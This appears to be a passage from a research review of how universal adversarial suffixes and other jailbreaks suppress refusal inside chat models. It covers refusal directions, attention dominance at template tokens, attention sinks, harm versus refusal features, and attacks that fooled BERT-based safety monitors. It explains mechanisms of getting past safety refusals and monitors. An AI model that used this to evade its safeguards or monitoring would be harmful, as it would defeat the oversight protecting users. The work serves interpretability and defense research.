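Other training can extend the effect. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on artificial examples that begin with part of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. After this training, attacks that supplied 40 harmful tokens succeeded only 4.5% of the time. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages also helps. Its measure of how strongly a model suppresses unsafe text averaged 9.0 over tokens 20 to 100 with staged training, compared with 3.3 with standard training.

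*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, but deliberately has a single token determine whether the model will help. The model writes this token after an assessment of the request, so refusal no longer depends on the first few words of the output. Training changes the model's predictions throughout the assessment, most strongly near that token.

A model's activations may still indicate harm after it has started a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment that inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn into the middle of a reply. Activations at these tokens clearly separated harmful replies from harmless ones, and the separation grew as the reply went on. Activations at the ordinary words of the reply gave a much weaker signal. The information therefore persists well beyond the opening, although standard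 training does little to make the model act on it there.

Qi and colleagues argue that safety training mainly affects the first few output tokens, and that GCG exploits this. If so, a suffix could work on many requests regardless of how many layers or heads detect the harm.

The table compares the tests, including those on directions and components from earlier sections.

| Sense of "localized" | Test | Result |
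|---|---|---|
| Few directions | Remove directions throughout the network | One is enough in many open models, but Qwen3 8B needed at least three to answer most harmful requests |
| Few layers | Remove each layer's own direction, with and without the strongest layer | 97% and 98% success in Llama-3.1-8B, so the strongest layer can be left alone |
| Few components | Remove the refusal direction from selected components' outputs | 28–48% of components gave 88–101% of the full effect in four models |
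| Few weights | Remove weights that matter for refusal but not for ordinary tasks | Under 3% was enough in Llama 2, but refusal also uses weights that it shares with other abilities |
| Few attention heads | Equalize the attention of selected heads, or silence them | Equalizing three fixed heads gave 72% success in Llama 2, while silencing up to five added at most 3 points |
| Dependent on attention | Remove Llama's refusal direction from models with other architectures | Unsafe answers rose from 10.5% to 44.0% in Falcon-Mamba, which has no attention |
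| Few output tokens | Supply the start of a reply, or protect the first tokens during fine-tuning | Five harmful tokens gave 42.1% success in Llama 2, and protecting the first five cut the effect of harmful fine-tuning from 88.9% to 4.6% |

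## What does a universal suffix do inside the model?

A suffix can't change the vectors at the request's positions, so it has to influence the reply through the template tokens or through the reply tokens, which can attend to it directly. Researchers have compared these routes by recording activations, blocking attention between chosen positions, and copying activations from one run to another.

### One suffix on Qwen 1.8B

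In their study of the refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues ran a small experiment on Qwen 1.8B, the smallest of their models. They used one adversarial suffix that worked on many requests and 128 harmful requests that the model normally refused. They ran each request alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The random suffixes were a control, since adding any text between the request and the reply might change the activations.

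At each layer, the cosine between the refusal direction and the activation at the prompt's last token was high for the harmful requests and stayed high with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level measured for 128 harmless requests. If the lengths of the activations stayed roughly the same, the suffix moved them along the refusal direction by about as much as the gap between harmful and harmless requests.

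To find the source of the drop, they projected the output of each attention head and MLP onto the refusal direction, then examined the eight heads that contributed most on harmful requests. With the adversarial suffix in place, these heads wrote far less along the refusal direction. The heads normally attended mainly to the request, but much of their attention shifted to the suffix.

A head's attention weights sum to 1, so attending to the suffix reduces its attention to other tokens. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to the request, and a suffix attracts three times as much raw weight as the rest of the prompt combined. The request's share falls to 20%. If the head's refusal signal comes entirely from the request, a quarter of that signal remains. This is the rival explanation from the toy model, with $g = 0.25$.

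The suffix could also add a component that points away from refusal. We can call this "opposition" and the loss of the request's signal "dilution". Both would lower the cosine, and both are compatible with a shift in attention. Arditi and colleagues describe the analysis as preliminary because it covers one suffix and one model. They also observed the shift in attention but did not reverse it to see whether refusals returned.

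### Cutting and restoring the path

Ben-Tov and colleagues intervened on the model, mainly with attention knockout, which stops chosen positions from attending to other chosen positions and leaves the rest of the model alone. When they stopped the template tokens from attending to the suffix, nearly all previously successful attacks failed, even though the suffix was still in the prompt and the reply tokens could still attend to it.

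Part of this result follows from the transformer architecture. The model computes the first word of its reply at the last template token. If no template token can attend to the suffix at any layer, the suffix can't affect that word, except by shifting the template tokens' positions. The model should therefore start its reply much as it would without the suffix, which for these requests means starting a refusal. The architecture doesn't guarantee that the refusal continues, because the reply tokens can still attend to the suffix directly. In practice, the reply rarely turned away from refusal, so the suffix has most of its effect before the reply begins.

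They also tested the opposite intervention, activation patching. They paired a failed attack with a successful one on the same request, then copied internal values at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. Using the same request matters because values from a different request could have carried over that request's subject as well as the effect of the suffix.

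Patching is also partly guaranteed to work, because copying enough of the state at the last template token would necessarily reproduce the first word. But the model generated the later words with the failed suffix still in its prompt, so the successful suffix wasn't needed once its effect had reached the template tokens.

Together, the two experiments show that the route through the template tokens is necessary for most of these attacks and usually sufficient. They don't show what information it carries. A suffix could produce the same results by completely obscuring the request or by canceling just a single refusal direction.

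### Dominance and universality

If a suffix works by dominating attention's output at the template tokens, suffixes that dominate it more should work on more requests. To test this, Ben-Tov and colleagues needed to measure how much of that output comes from the suffix. Attention weights alone don't measure this well, because a token with a small weight can still contribute a large vector, and contributions can cancel each other out.

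Let $c_j$ be what attention brings to a template token from position $j$. It is the attention weight multiplied by the vector that the heads read from that position. Attention's total output at the template token is $a = \sum_j c_j$. A simple version of a dominance score for the suffix $s$ is

$$D(s) = \frac{a \cdot \sum_{j \in s} c_j}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

For example, if the total is $(4, 3)$ and the suffix supplies $(4, 2)$ of it, the suffix's score is $22/25 = 0.88$. The rest of the prompt supplies $(0, 1)$ and scores 0.12. The scores always add up to 1, though one part's score can exceed 1 if another part's score is negative.

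Across 350 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, the correlation between dominance at layer 20 and universality was 0.55, and in Qwen2.5 1.5B it was 0.62. These correlations are substantial, but 0.55 accounts for only about 30% of the variation in universality. Two equally dominant suffixes can therefore have quite different universality scores, perhaps because they write different things at the template tokens.

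The correlation might also arise because success leads to high dominance, rather than the reverse. A model that is about to comply may process its prompt differently from one that is about to refuse, in a way that raises dominance. More universal suffixes succeed more often, so they would then have higher average dominance for that reason alone. To check this, Ben-Tov and colleagues looked only at attempts that the model refused, and found that more universal suffixes still tended to be more dominant.

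Changing the search objective to reward suffixes for attracting attention nearly doubled Gemma's average universality score, which is evidence that doesn't rely on correlation. The researchers also tested the reverse as a defense, damping the largest 1% of the contributions that reach the template tokens. The attack success rate fell from 60% to between 9% and 24%, while performance on ordinary tasks fell by about 2% or less.

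The starting rate of 60% reflects how the prompts were sampled for this test, so it isn't an estimate of how often GCG suffixes work. The relative reduction of 60 to 85% is more meaningful. Since damping so few contributions did little harm to ordinary tasks, the model probably doesn't need such extreme contributions for most of what it does. An attacker who knew about the defense could search for suffixes that spread their influence more evenly, and these might still work despite the damping.

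### Attention sinks

A few meaningless tokens may attract so much attention because they exploit a tendency language models already have. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that language models give a large share of their attention to the first token of a text, even when it means very little. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Gu and colleagues found sinks in small models as well as large ones, and traced the sinks to pretraining, before a model has learned to refuse anything.

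Sinks are also useful to the model. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) describe them as crucial for fluent text, though they also link them to a failure in which models asked to repeat a single word drift into unrelated text. A defense that removed every sink would therefore probably damage the model.

*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* (2026) connects this pattern to refusal. It found that tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to become sinks, as punctuation marks and template tokens often do. Amplifying the influence of these sinks raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it cut success by up to 84%. These changes are relative, so a 276% increase would take an attack from a 20% success rate to about 75%, and an 84% reduction would take one from 50% to 8%. The largest reduction is close to Ben-Tov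 and colleagues' best result from damping.

The same paper traced the effect to the refusal direction. The sinks add small changes along this direction at each layer, and these accumulate until the residual stream no longer points toward refusal. This seems more like opposition than dilution. If absorbing attention were enough, any string of strong sinks should stop a model from refusing, but a row of punctuation marks normally doesn't. An effective suffix probably has to both attract attention and shift the residual stream away from refusal.

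However, different architectures may produce attention sinks through different circuits. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identified three parts of GPT-2-style models that interact to produce sinks, but models built without any one of these parts still developed them. A suffix that exploits sinks in one model might therefore do nothing in another, even if both models refuse in the same way.

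### Does the suffix dilute the request or oppose refusal?

If a suffix only dilutes the request, its own tokens should contribute roughly nothing along the refusal direction, but if it opposes refusal, they should contribute negative amounts.

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, measured this in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used several kinds of attack, including GCG, and kept only cases where the model refused the original request but complied with the attacked version. From about 10,000 attempts, this left 378 pairs for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3. They then took the refusal direction from a middle layer and estimated how much each attention head in earlier layers contributed to it at the end of the prompt.

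In Llama 3, 118 of the 416 heads examined gave clearly different readings for harmful and harmless requests. Under attack, the readings stayed similar in 80 of these heads, fell in 21 and rose in 17. Most of the decreases were in the first four layers, while most of the increases were in layers 5 to 12. Llama 2 showed a similar pattern, with readings falling in 20 heads and rising in 19. So the attacks didn't weaken the refusal signal evenly throughout the network.

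Yin and colleagues then split each head's reading into the part that came from the request and the part that came from the attack text. The attack text contributed a median of about −1.5 standard deviations, measured against harmless prompts, in heads whose readings fell, and about +1.5 in heads whose readings rose. The request's tokens contributed little in either group, with medians within ±0.15.

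The negative contributions are direct evidence of opposition in at least some heads. They don't rule out dilution, because the request's tokens may have contributed more before the attack took attention away from them. The analysis compares different heads under attack, so it can't show how much the request's contribution changed. It also mixes types of attack, so part of the pattern may come from long prompts that have little in common with a GCG suffix.

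Yin and colleagues tested whether suppressing the heads that fell is enough to stop refusals. They ran harmful requests without the attack and pushed these heads' outputs against the refusal direction. Pushing eight heads raised the attack success rate from about zero to 95.0% in Llama 3 and 81.6% in Llama 2. Pushing all the heads that fell gave 99.5% and 83.7%, while pushing an equal number of random heads gave 4.0% and 10.2%.

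This is a striking effect from so few heads, but the experiment has the same weakness as some of the earlier ones on attention heads, because it pushes the heads' outputs in a harmful direction instead of switching the heads off. It shows that a bad signal from eight heads can overcome refusal, which is what an attacker needs, but not that refusal normally relies on those heads. Yin and colleagues make a similarly limited claim, describing this as one sufficient route and noting that real attacks might also use others.

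### Harm features and refusal features

A suffix might stop a refusal by hiding a request's harm from the model or by breaking the link between recognizing harm and refusing. Arditi and colleagues found that their own suffix strongly suppressed the refusal direction, whereas earlier work they cited had found that adversarial suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. The two findings are compatible if harm and refusal are separate signals, as Zhao and colleagues later argued.

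In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) separated these signals into individual features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of seven categories of harm, they picked the 20 features close to the refusal direction that had the largest estimated effect on the model's first word. They treated the features that appeared in all seven sets, seven in Gemma and ten in Llama, as refusal features, and those that appeared in only some sets as harm features.

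Suppressing the harm features weakened the refusal features, as expected if the first feed into the second. Forcing the harm features to negative values lowered the activity of the refusal features at the template tokens by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Doing the same to random sets of 100 times as many features lowered it by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. Suppressing the harm features also made the model much less likely to begin its reply with "I", the usual start of a refusal.

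Yeo and colleagues couldn't get GCG to work on either Gemma or Llama, although Ben-Tov and colleagues found many effective GCG suffixes for the same Gemma model. Yeo and colleagues therefore used readable suffixes that present the request as fiction or satire. These suffixes lowered the activity of the refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. Directly suppressing the harm features lowered the activity of the refusal features by about half in each model.

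Yeo and colleagues also added a suffix one token at a time. In an example from Gemma, a single word that framed the request as fiction sharply reduced the activation of the refusal features. After that, suppressing the harm features made much less difference. They conclude that such words affect refusal features much as suppressing the harm features does. A simpler possibility is that once the refusal features are nearly inactive, nothing can lower them much further.

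A suffix can't change the harm features at the request's tokens, because it comes after them. It must either alter how information from those features reaches the template tokens or act on the refusal features there. A readable suffix may also work partly through its meaning, since asking for a violent scene in a story is different from asking for instructions for violence. A meaningless GCG suffix doesn't give the request a harmless interpretation, so it could work differently.

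A separate test used harmful requests rewritten to look innocent. Compared with versions that stated the harm openly, the successful rewrites lowered the refusal features by 73% in Gemma and 40% in Llama. The harm features fell by 49% in Gemma but only 10% in Llama, so Llama could comply even when its harm signal stayed mostly intact.

### A bottleneck is not the same as narrow refusal

These experiments locate a bottleneck at a handful of template tokens. Information about the request has to reach these tokens for the model to refuse from the start of its reply, and a suffix placed just before them can interfere with this. The experiments show localization by position, but they provide little evidence about how many directions, heads or layers the model uses to decide whether to refuse once the information arrives.

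As in the toy model, a suffix that masked the request there would turn off many detectors as easily as one. Either way, nothing would be left to activate the refusal direction, so its activation would fall to the level seen on harmless requests, as it did in Qwen 1.8B. That measurement therefore doesn't distinguish a narrow mechanism from a broad one.

The bottleneck isn't specific to safety either, because every reply starts from the same template tokens. Attention sinks also develop before safety training, which fits the earlier suggestion that universal suffixes exploit a general step in how chat models begin their replies.

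A narrow mechanism is somewhat more likely if a suffix works by opposition than if it works by dilution. If the suffix writes one fixed signal against refusal, and that signal works on many different requests, the detectors for those requests must have something in common. The evidence from sinks and from individual tokens points this way, but neither result shows how much of a suffix's universality comes from opposition and how much from dilution.

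A more direct test would remove only the part of a universal suffix's contribution that lies along the refusal direction, while leaving the attention weights unchanged. If the model refused again, the suffix would have depended on opposing that direction. If it still complied, either dilution or some other direction would be responsible. Comparing the template-token activations for different requests would also help, because a suffix that drowns out the request should make those activations converge.

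### How the model can still answer

Successful attacks produce detailed answers to the original request, even when the suffix weakens the request's influence on the template tokens. This is probably because the model needs very little information about the request to begin agreeing, since "Sure" is a plausible first word for an answer on almost any topic.

The model gets the details of the request later, when the reply tokens can attend directly to the unchanged request. In Zou and colleagues' version of GCG, the target opening also restates the request, so once the model has written that opening, later tokens can attend to the subject there too.

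The model could also detect the harm in the request while processing its reply tokens and refuse partway through, but this happens less often than it could because safety training mostly shapes the first few words of a reply.

Attention knockout could test this explanation. If an experimenter lets an attack succeed but stops the reply tokens from attending to the request, the model should still agree to help, but then lose track of the subject unless the opening of the reply has already restated it. Stopping the reply tokens from attending to the suffix should matter much less.

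Some information about harm also seems to survive at the end of the prompt. Yin and colleagues averaged the absolute size of the attention heads' refusal readings in the middle layers. Under attack, this average was 56% of its normal level for harmful requests in Llama 2 and 72% in Llama 3. Suppressing the heads whose readings had risen lowered the average by a further 18% and 14%. Those heads therefore account for some of the remaining activity, but most of it must come from elsewhere.

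These averages may overstate how much of the refusal signal survived, because absolute values ignore the sign. If one head contributes +2 and another −2, their average absolute value is 2 even though they sum to zero. Such cancellation could also explain why heads in the Llama models stayed active under attack while the overall signal along the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B fell to the level of harmless requests.

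A detector built from such readings provides better evidence that the information survives. Yin and colleagues built one by combining the readings that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, without training a new classifier. They compared it with the model's refusals using macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives harmful and harmless prompts equal weight. On SALAD-Bench, a set that includes attacks, the refusals of a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters scored 0.270, while the detector scored 0.976. The gain was smaller for Llama-2-7B, from 0.581 to 0.649, and on another set of attacks the detector did slightly worse than the model's refusals. In the Gemma model, at least, the activations often distinguished harmful from harmless prompts when the reply did not.

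## Do different universal attacks take the same route?

If independently found attacks all make the same change inside a model, they probably exploit a weak point that different requests share. If the changes differ, studying one attack reveals only one of several ways around refusal. Attacks can also have the same effect at one stage and different effects at another. For example, a meaningless suffix and a hand-written story might weaken the same refusal signal by different means, and a researcher who measured only that signal would see no difference.

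### Ten thousand suffixes per model

To study transfer, Ball and colleagues ran GCG on Qwen 2.5 3B, Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, using 100 random seeds for each of 100 harmful requests. This gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They paired each suffix with the 99 requests it wasn't made for, giving 990,000 pairs per model, and looked for measurements that predicted which pairs would succeed.

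Let $a$ be the activation at the end of the prompt for a request alone, $a'$ the activation with a suffix added, and $\hat r$ the refusal direction. The request's refusal connectivity is $\hat r \cdot a$, or how strongly it activates the refusal direction without a suffix. The other two measurements describe what the suffix does:

$$\text{suffix push} = \hat r \cdot a - \hat r \cdot a', \qquad \text{orthogonal shift} = \big\lVert (a' - a) + (\text{suffix push})\,\hat r \big\rVert$$

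The orthogonal shift is the length of the movement left after removing the part along the refusal direction. In the earlier two-dimensional example, $\hat r$ was $(0.6, 0.8)$ and a harmful request at $(5, 5)$ had a component of 7 along it. If a suffix moves this request to $(3, 0)$, the component falls to 1.8. The suffix push is 5.2 and the orthogonal shift is 1.4.

In all four models, the three least successful suffixes barely lowered the average cosine similarity with the refusal direction, while the three most successful ones lowered it sharply. This extends what Arditi and colleagues saw with a single suffix on Qwen 1.8B.

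Ball and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression with all three measurements and their pairwise products. They also included separate baselines for each request's vulnerability and each suffix's strength, to cover differences the measurements miss. The first three rows of the table give the change in the log-odds of success when a measurement rises by one standard deviation.

| | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
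|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variance explained by the measurements | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |
| Variance explained with baselines added | 84% | 87% | 83% | 66% |

Suffix push is the strongest predictor in three of the models. In Vicuna, refusal connectivity is a stronger predictor, perhaps because it varies more between requests in that model, which answers some harmful requests without any suffix. For a typical pair in Qwen, the regression gives about a 3% chance of success, and increasing suffix push by one standard deviation raises this to 39%.

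On its own, a larger orthogonal shift also predicted success in every model. When the regression included push, the shift's effect shrank, and in two models it became negative. Movement in other directions therefore seems to matter mainly because it tends to accompany push. But the orthogonal shift measures only how far the activation moves outside the refusal direction, so the regression can't show whether different suffixes move it the same way in those thousands of dimensions.

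Ball and colleagues also tested whether suffixes worked better on requests similar to the ones they were made for. The suffixes worked only slightly better on those requests, and similarity explained at most 5% of the variance. If each suffix mainly disabled a detector for one kind of harm, similarity should have mattered much more.

Push may also partly reflect an attack's success rather than cause it. Activation along the refusal direction near the end of the prompt indicates whether the model is about to refuse, so almost anything that prevents a refusal should lower it.

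### Why the measurements explain less in Llama 3.2

The measurements, which statisticians call fixed effects, explain 69% of the variance in Qwen and only 19% in Llama 3.2. We can work out where this gap comes from. The usual formula for this kind of regression is

$$R^2_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{V_f}{V_f + V_b + \pi^2/3}$$

where $V_f$ is the variance in log-odds due to the measurements, $V_b$ is the variance due to the baselines, and $\pi^2/3$ (about 3.3) represents chance. If Ball and colleagues used this formula, $V_f$ is between about 12 and 14 in the other three models but only 1.9 in Llama 3.2. The baselines contribute 4.5 in Llama 3.2, compared with 3.0 in Qwen and 4.7 in Llama 2. So Llama 3.2 doesn't have unusually large unexplained differences between its requests or suffixes. Instead, the three measurements predict much less about it.

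One reason may be that few suffixes work on Llama 3.2, where about 1.4% of pairs succeeded in a test with 20 requests. If most suffixes hardly push at all, one standard deviation of push is a small change and would have a small effect even if push worked as it does in Qwen. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the fitted chance of success for a typical pair is even lower in Llama 2, yet the measurements explain 59% of the variance there.

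The refusal direction might also be a poorer measure of refusal in Llama 3.2, the smallest of the four models, or the model's suffixes might work partly through other directions. A further experiment slightly supports the second explanation. When Ball and colleagues changed the GCG objective to reward push, the success rate on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings. Rewarding orthogonal shift, which moves activations in other directions, raised it from 1.5% to 2.7%. The second test was much smaller, with 53 successes in 2,000 attempts at the best setting, so it doesn't show that orthogonal shift is more effective, but it helped at least as much as push in the model where push predicts success least.

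### Suffixes made for a single request

In *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) used GCG to make 50 suffixes for Llama 2, each for a different harmful request, and tried every suffix on all 50 requests. The best suffix worked on 88% of the requests (92% in an earlier version, *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*), but only 34% of the suffixes worked on the request they were made for. On Llama 3, the best suffix worked on 18% of the requests, and 2% of the suffixes worked on the request they were made for.

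The researchers chose the best suffix using the same requests they tested it on, so the 88% isn't a universality score in the sense used here and is probably too high. If all 50 suffixes really worked on 75% of requests, luck alone would make the best one appear to work on roughly 88%. But luck of this size can't explain the gap between 34% and 88%.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the best suffixes switch off a general safety mechanism instead of just forcing the response to open a particular way. They support this with an attack they designed to suppress the refusal direction, which had a 25% success rate on a specially hardened version of Llama 3, compared with 2.5% for ordinary GCG.

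They also offer explanations that concern the search more than the model. GCG rarely finds the best possible suffix for a request, so a lucky suffix made for another request can easily beat the one it finds. Scores varied widely when they repeated the search with ten random seeds, and some requests consistently produced better suffixes than others. The average suffix even did better across all the requests than on the one it was made for, which suggests that the search objective is often a poor guide.

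These explanations account for why a universal suffix can beat a tailored one, but not for why a single string works on so many different requests. A single string can do that only if the model processes those requests partly in the same way, whether through a safety mechanism or a general step such as choosing the first word of the reply.

### Similar changes across searches

Ben-Tov and colleagues write that more universal suffixes "appear to converge to" strong dominance of the model's attention. LeVi, Himelstein and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Attack Initializations as Extractors of Compliance Directions*, make a similar claim about directions. They define an attack's direction as the average difference between activations with and without the attack text, and measured it every 100 steps while GCG ran on Llama 2. The direction after 100 steps had a cosine similarity of 0.91 with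 the direction after 500 steps. As the search continued, the direction also pointed further away from refusal. They conclude that each gradient-based attack gradually converges on a single "compliance direction".

This shows that a search keeps moving activations in much the same way, but not that independent attacks do. The suffix at step 500 developed from the one at step 400, so some similarity is inevitable. LeVi and colleagues also define the compliance direction separately for each attack.

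Averaging can also make changes look more alike than they are. Suppose an attack changes the activations of different requests in directions with pairwise cosines of 0.3. The average changes for two separate groups of 100 requests would have a cosine of about 0.98, because averaging cancels most of the differences between individual requests.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* (2026) compares independently optimized attacks on four classifiers from the BERT family, small language models used here to label text as safe or unsafe. In all four, the adversarial signal first formed in early MLP layers at the suffix's positions, and attention then carried it to the rest of the text. Separate GCG attacks relied on the same small set of MLP neurons. The researchers worked out what these neurons respond to and used this to write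 readable text that fooled both the classifiers and safety monitors about ten times larger.

The readable examples didn't come from GCG, so the weak point isn't just a quirk of that search. But these classifiers only assign labels, so they have no refusals to suppress. BERT models also let every token attend to later ones, so a suffix can change the vectors at the request's own positions, which it can't do in the chat models discussed here.

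For chat models, *From Stories to Features* (2026) compares the effects of GCG suffixes with 1,036 concept directions, each computed from pairs of stories expressing opposite concepts. In several models, suffixes moved the activation at the last template token toward concepts such as generating harmful content and disclosing secrets. In Qwen3-8B, steering against these directions reduced a harmful-compliance score (on a scale of 0 to 1) from 0.527 to 0.079, while random directions reduced it to 0.377. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score fell from 0.340 to 0.201, and random directions had almost no effect.

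So suffixes from separate searches seem to depend on some of the same directions. The concept names are less informative, because a reading on one direction can come from a related direction nearby. With over 1,000 candidates, several of the largest shifts might reflect a single underlying change.

### Hand-written jailbreaks

All of these attacks came from GCG or closely related methods. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) compared 26 types of jailbreak, most of them written by people. Some ask the model to play a character, write a poem or begin with a set phrase, and two use GCG suffixes. For each type that worked, they computed a jailbreak vector, the average change in a middle layer's activations when they applied the jailbreak to a request.

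In four models that are fairly easy to jailbreak, these jailbreak vectors had average cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66 with one another. They were much less similar to a vector for translating requests into Italian, which didn't jailbreak the models, and to an unrelated vector for happiness. So the similarity isn't simply a result of all activations pointing roughly the same way.

Next, they took successful jailbreaks and subtracted the vectors, including those from other jailbreak types, from the model's activations. The table covers five of their seven models and gives the share of jailbreaks that still worked.

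| Model | After subtracting jailbreak vectors | Same vectors without their harmfulness component | After subtracting a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 58% | 80% |

The vector from GCG suffixes stopped every jailbreak tested in the two Vicuna models and Qwen1.5, even though the text of the other jailbreak types has nothing in common with those suffixes.

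There is a simpler explanation for this than a shared mechanism. In most of the models, the jailbreak vectors point away from the direction for harmfulness, so subtracting one makes a request look more harmful. Subtracting one jailbreak type's vector could therefore stop another type just by making the model more likely to refuse, however the second type works.

The middle column tests this by removing the harmfulness component before subtracting the vectors. In most models the vectors then stopped far fewer jailbreaks, so harmfulness accounts for much of the effect. They still did better than random vectors, which suggests that the jailbreaks share something else too. In MPT, removing the harmfulness component made almost no difference, so suppressing harmfulness is probably not what its jailbreaks have in common.

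How much a jailbreak lowered the harmfulness signal also didn't predict how often it worked. Asking for a poem was among the jailbreaks that lowered the signal most, but it succeeded only 30 to 63% of the time. In Qwen1.5, one role-playing prompt lowered the signal relatively little and succeeded about 96% of the time. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery suggest that some jailbreaks leave the model able to detect harm but prevent it from acting on that, or make its tendency to follow instructions outweigh its tendency to refuse.

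### Features specific to each attack

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts made with 35 attack methods and ran them on five models. They trained probes on the activation at the prompt's last token to predict whether an attempt would succeed. Some probes were linear, and others were small neural networks that can detect more complicated patterns.

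The probes were at least 70% accurate on new examples of attacks they had seen in training, and over 80% in three of the models. Kirch and colleagues also left one attack method out of the training data and tested the probes on it. Average accuracy ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and the kind of probe, where guessing would give 50%. The highest figures all came from Ministral 8B, which they describe as lacking safety fine-tuning.

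A probe can perform poorly on new attacks even if every attack has the same effect on refusal. Some methods succeed far more often than others. On Llama 3.1 8B, the median method worked 4% of the time and the best one 40%. A probe can therefore predict success fairly well just by identifying which method an attempt uses, but this doesn't help with an unfamiliar method. Kirch and colleagues balanced the numbers of successes and failures in their training data, which doesn't prevent this problem.

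Kirch and colleagues also steered the models with the probes. Without steering, the models complied with 21% of plainly worded harmful requests on average. Steering with a linear probe raised this to 28%, and steering with an MLP probe, which is nonlinear, raised it to 41%. They take this as evidence that models encode the features behind jailbreaks nonlinearly.

However, the other nonlinear probe, a small transformer, reached only 24%, less than the linear one. The MLP method also calculates a separate adjustment for each activation, while the linear method adds the same vector everywhere, so this flexibility may explain part of its advantage. A linear probe's direction also isn't necessarily the best one for steering. Arditi and colleagues stopped most refusals in many models with a single direction they found another way. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that there might be universal features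 their probes can't detect.

Even if attacks use different features, a model may still have only one refusal mechanism, because very different shifts can all defeat the same detector, as in the toy model.

### A different route to the same signal

An ordinary instruction to answer in a certain format can also prevent refusals. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Llama refused about one in ten questions when they were open-ended. It almost never refused when the questions were multiple-choice and the prompt asked for only a letter. In that format, it was about as accurate on questions it usually refused as on the others.

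The instruction to reply with only a letter therefore works much like a universal attack, although a single letter reveals far less than a written answer. To find which part of the prompt mattered, Epifantsev and colleagues took 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form. When the prompt included the answer options but no instruction about format, the probability that Llama's reply would begin with "I", the usual start of a refusal, was about 0.5. Adding the instruction to reply with only a letter cut this to about 0.05. Just telling the model that the question was multiple-choice left it between 0.34 and 0.52.

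The refusal direction was also much less active in multiple-choice form. At layer 11, the questions Llama usually refused had a cosine of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction in open-ended form but only about 0.035 in multiple-choice form, close to the value of about 0.03 for harmless prompts. Results for Qwen3 suggested the same pattern but were weak and noisy.

Epifantsev and colleagues argue that choosing a letter competes with refusing. When they silenced the ten attention heads in Llama that contributed most to the letter, the probability that the response started with "I" rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Silencing random heads in the same layers changed little. In Qwen3, silencing such heads didn't bring refusals back.

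Competition from these heads probably explains only a small part of the effect. The probability recovered to 0.05, compared with 0.5 without the format instruction. The heads are also in layers 24 to 31, but activation along the refusal direction was already low at layer 11, so something earlier in the network must have reduced it.

Whatever the earlier cause is, it probably differs from the one in a GCG attack. A GCG suffix draws attention to meaningless tokens, whereas the format instruction gives the model a clear alternative to writing an answer. Both leave activation along the refusal direction about as low as it is for harmless prompts, so someone who measured only suffix push would think they worked the same way.

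### When attacks agree because of the search

GCG optimizes for responses that open with agreement, so every successful suffix has to change the activation at the last template token in a way that favors "Sure" over "I". Researchers usually measure the refusal direction at or near that token. Suffixes found this way would therefore tend to produce similar measurements even if their effects earlier in the network had little in common.

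The search is also biased toward the weak points that are easiest for it to find. Suppose a model has two weak points and GCG finds the first 99% of the time. Of 10,000 suffixes, about 9,900 would exploit the first weak point, and an average over all of them would hide the second. A large collection shows precisely which attacks GCG tends to find, but it may cover only a narrow range of possible attacks. The suffixes also all come after the request, and Eddoubi and colleagues' results suggest that prefixes can work differently.

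Suffixes from separate searches may not be fully independent either. Attackers often start a new search from a suffix that worked on another request, as LeVi and colleagues do. If 50 suffixes all derive from the same successful string, their similarity is weak evidence of how many other strings would have worked.

Comparing search methods is useful here only if their objectives also differ. Huang and colleagues found that two other methods also produced suffixes that worked on many requests, so the effect doesn't depend on how GCG replaces tokens. But both methods used GCG's objective, which could still be the cause.

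Hand-written jailbreaks and format instructions are a better comparison because nobody optimized them to produce a particular opening. They also weaken signals related to harm or refusal in most of the models tested. This makes it less likely that the agreement comes entirely from GCG, and suggests that many attacks affect a common signal late in the prompt. It is much weaker evidence that they reach this signal in the same way.

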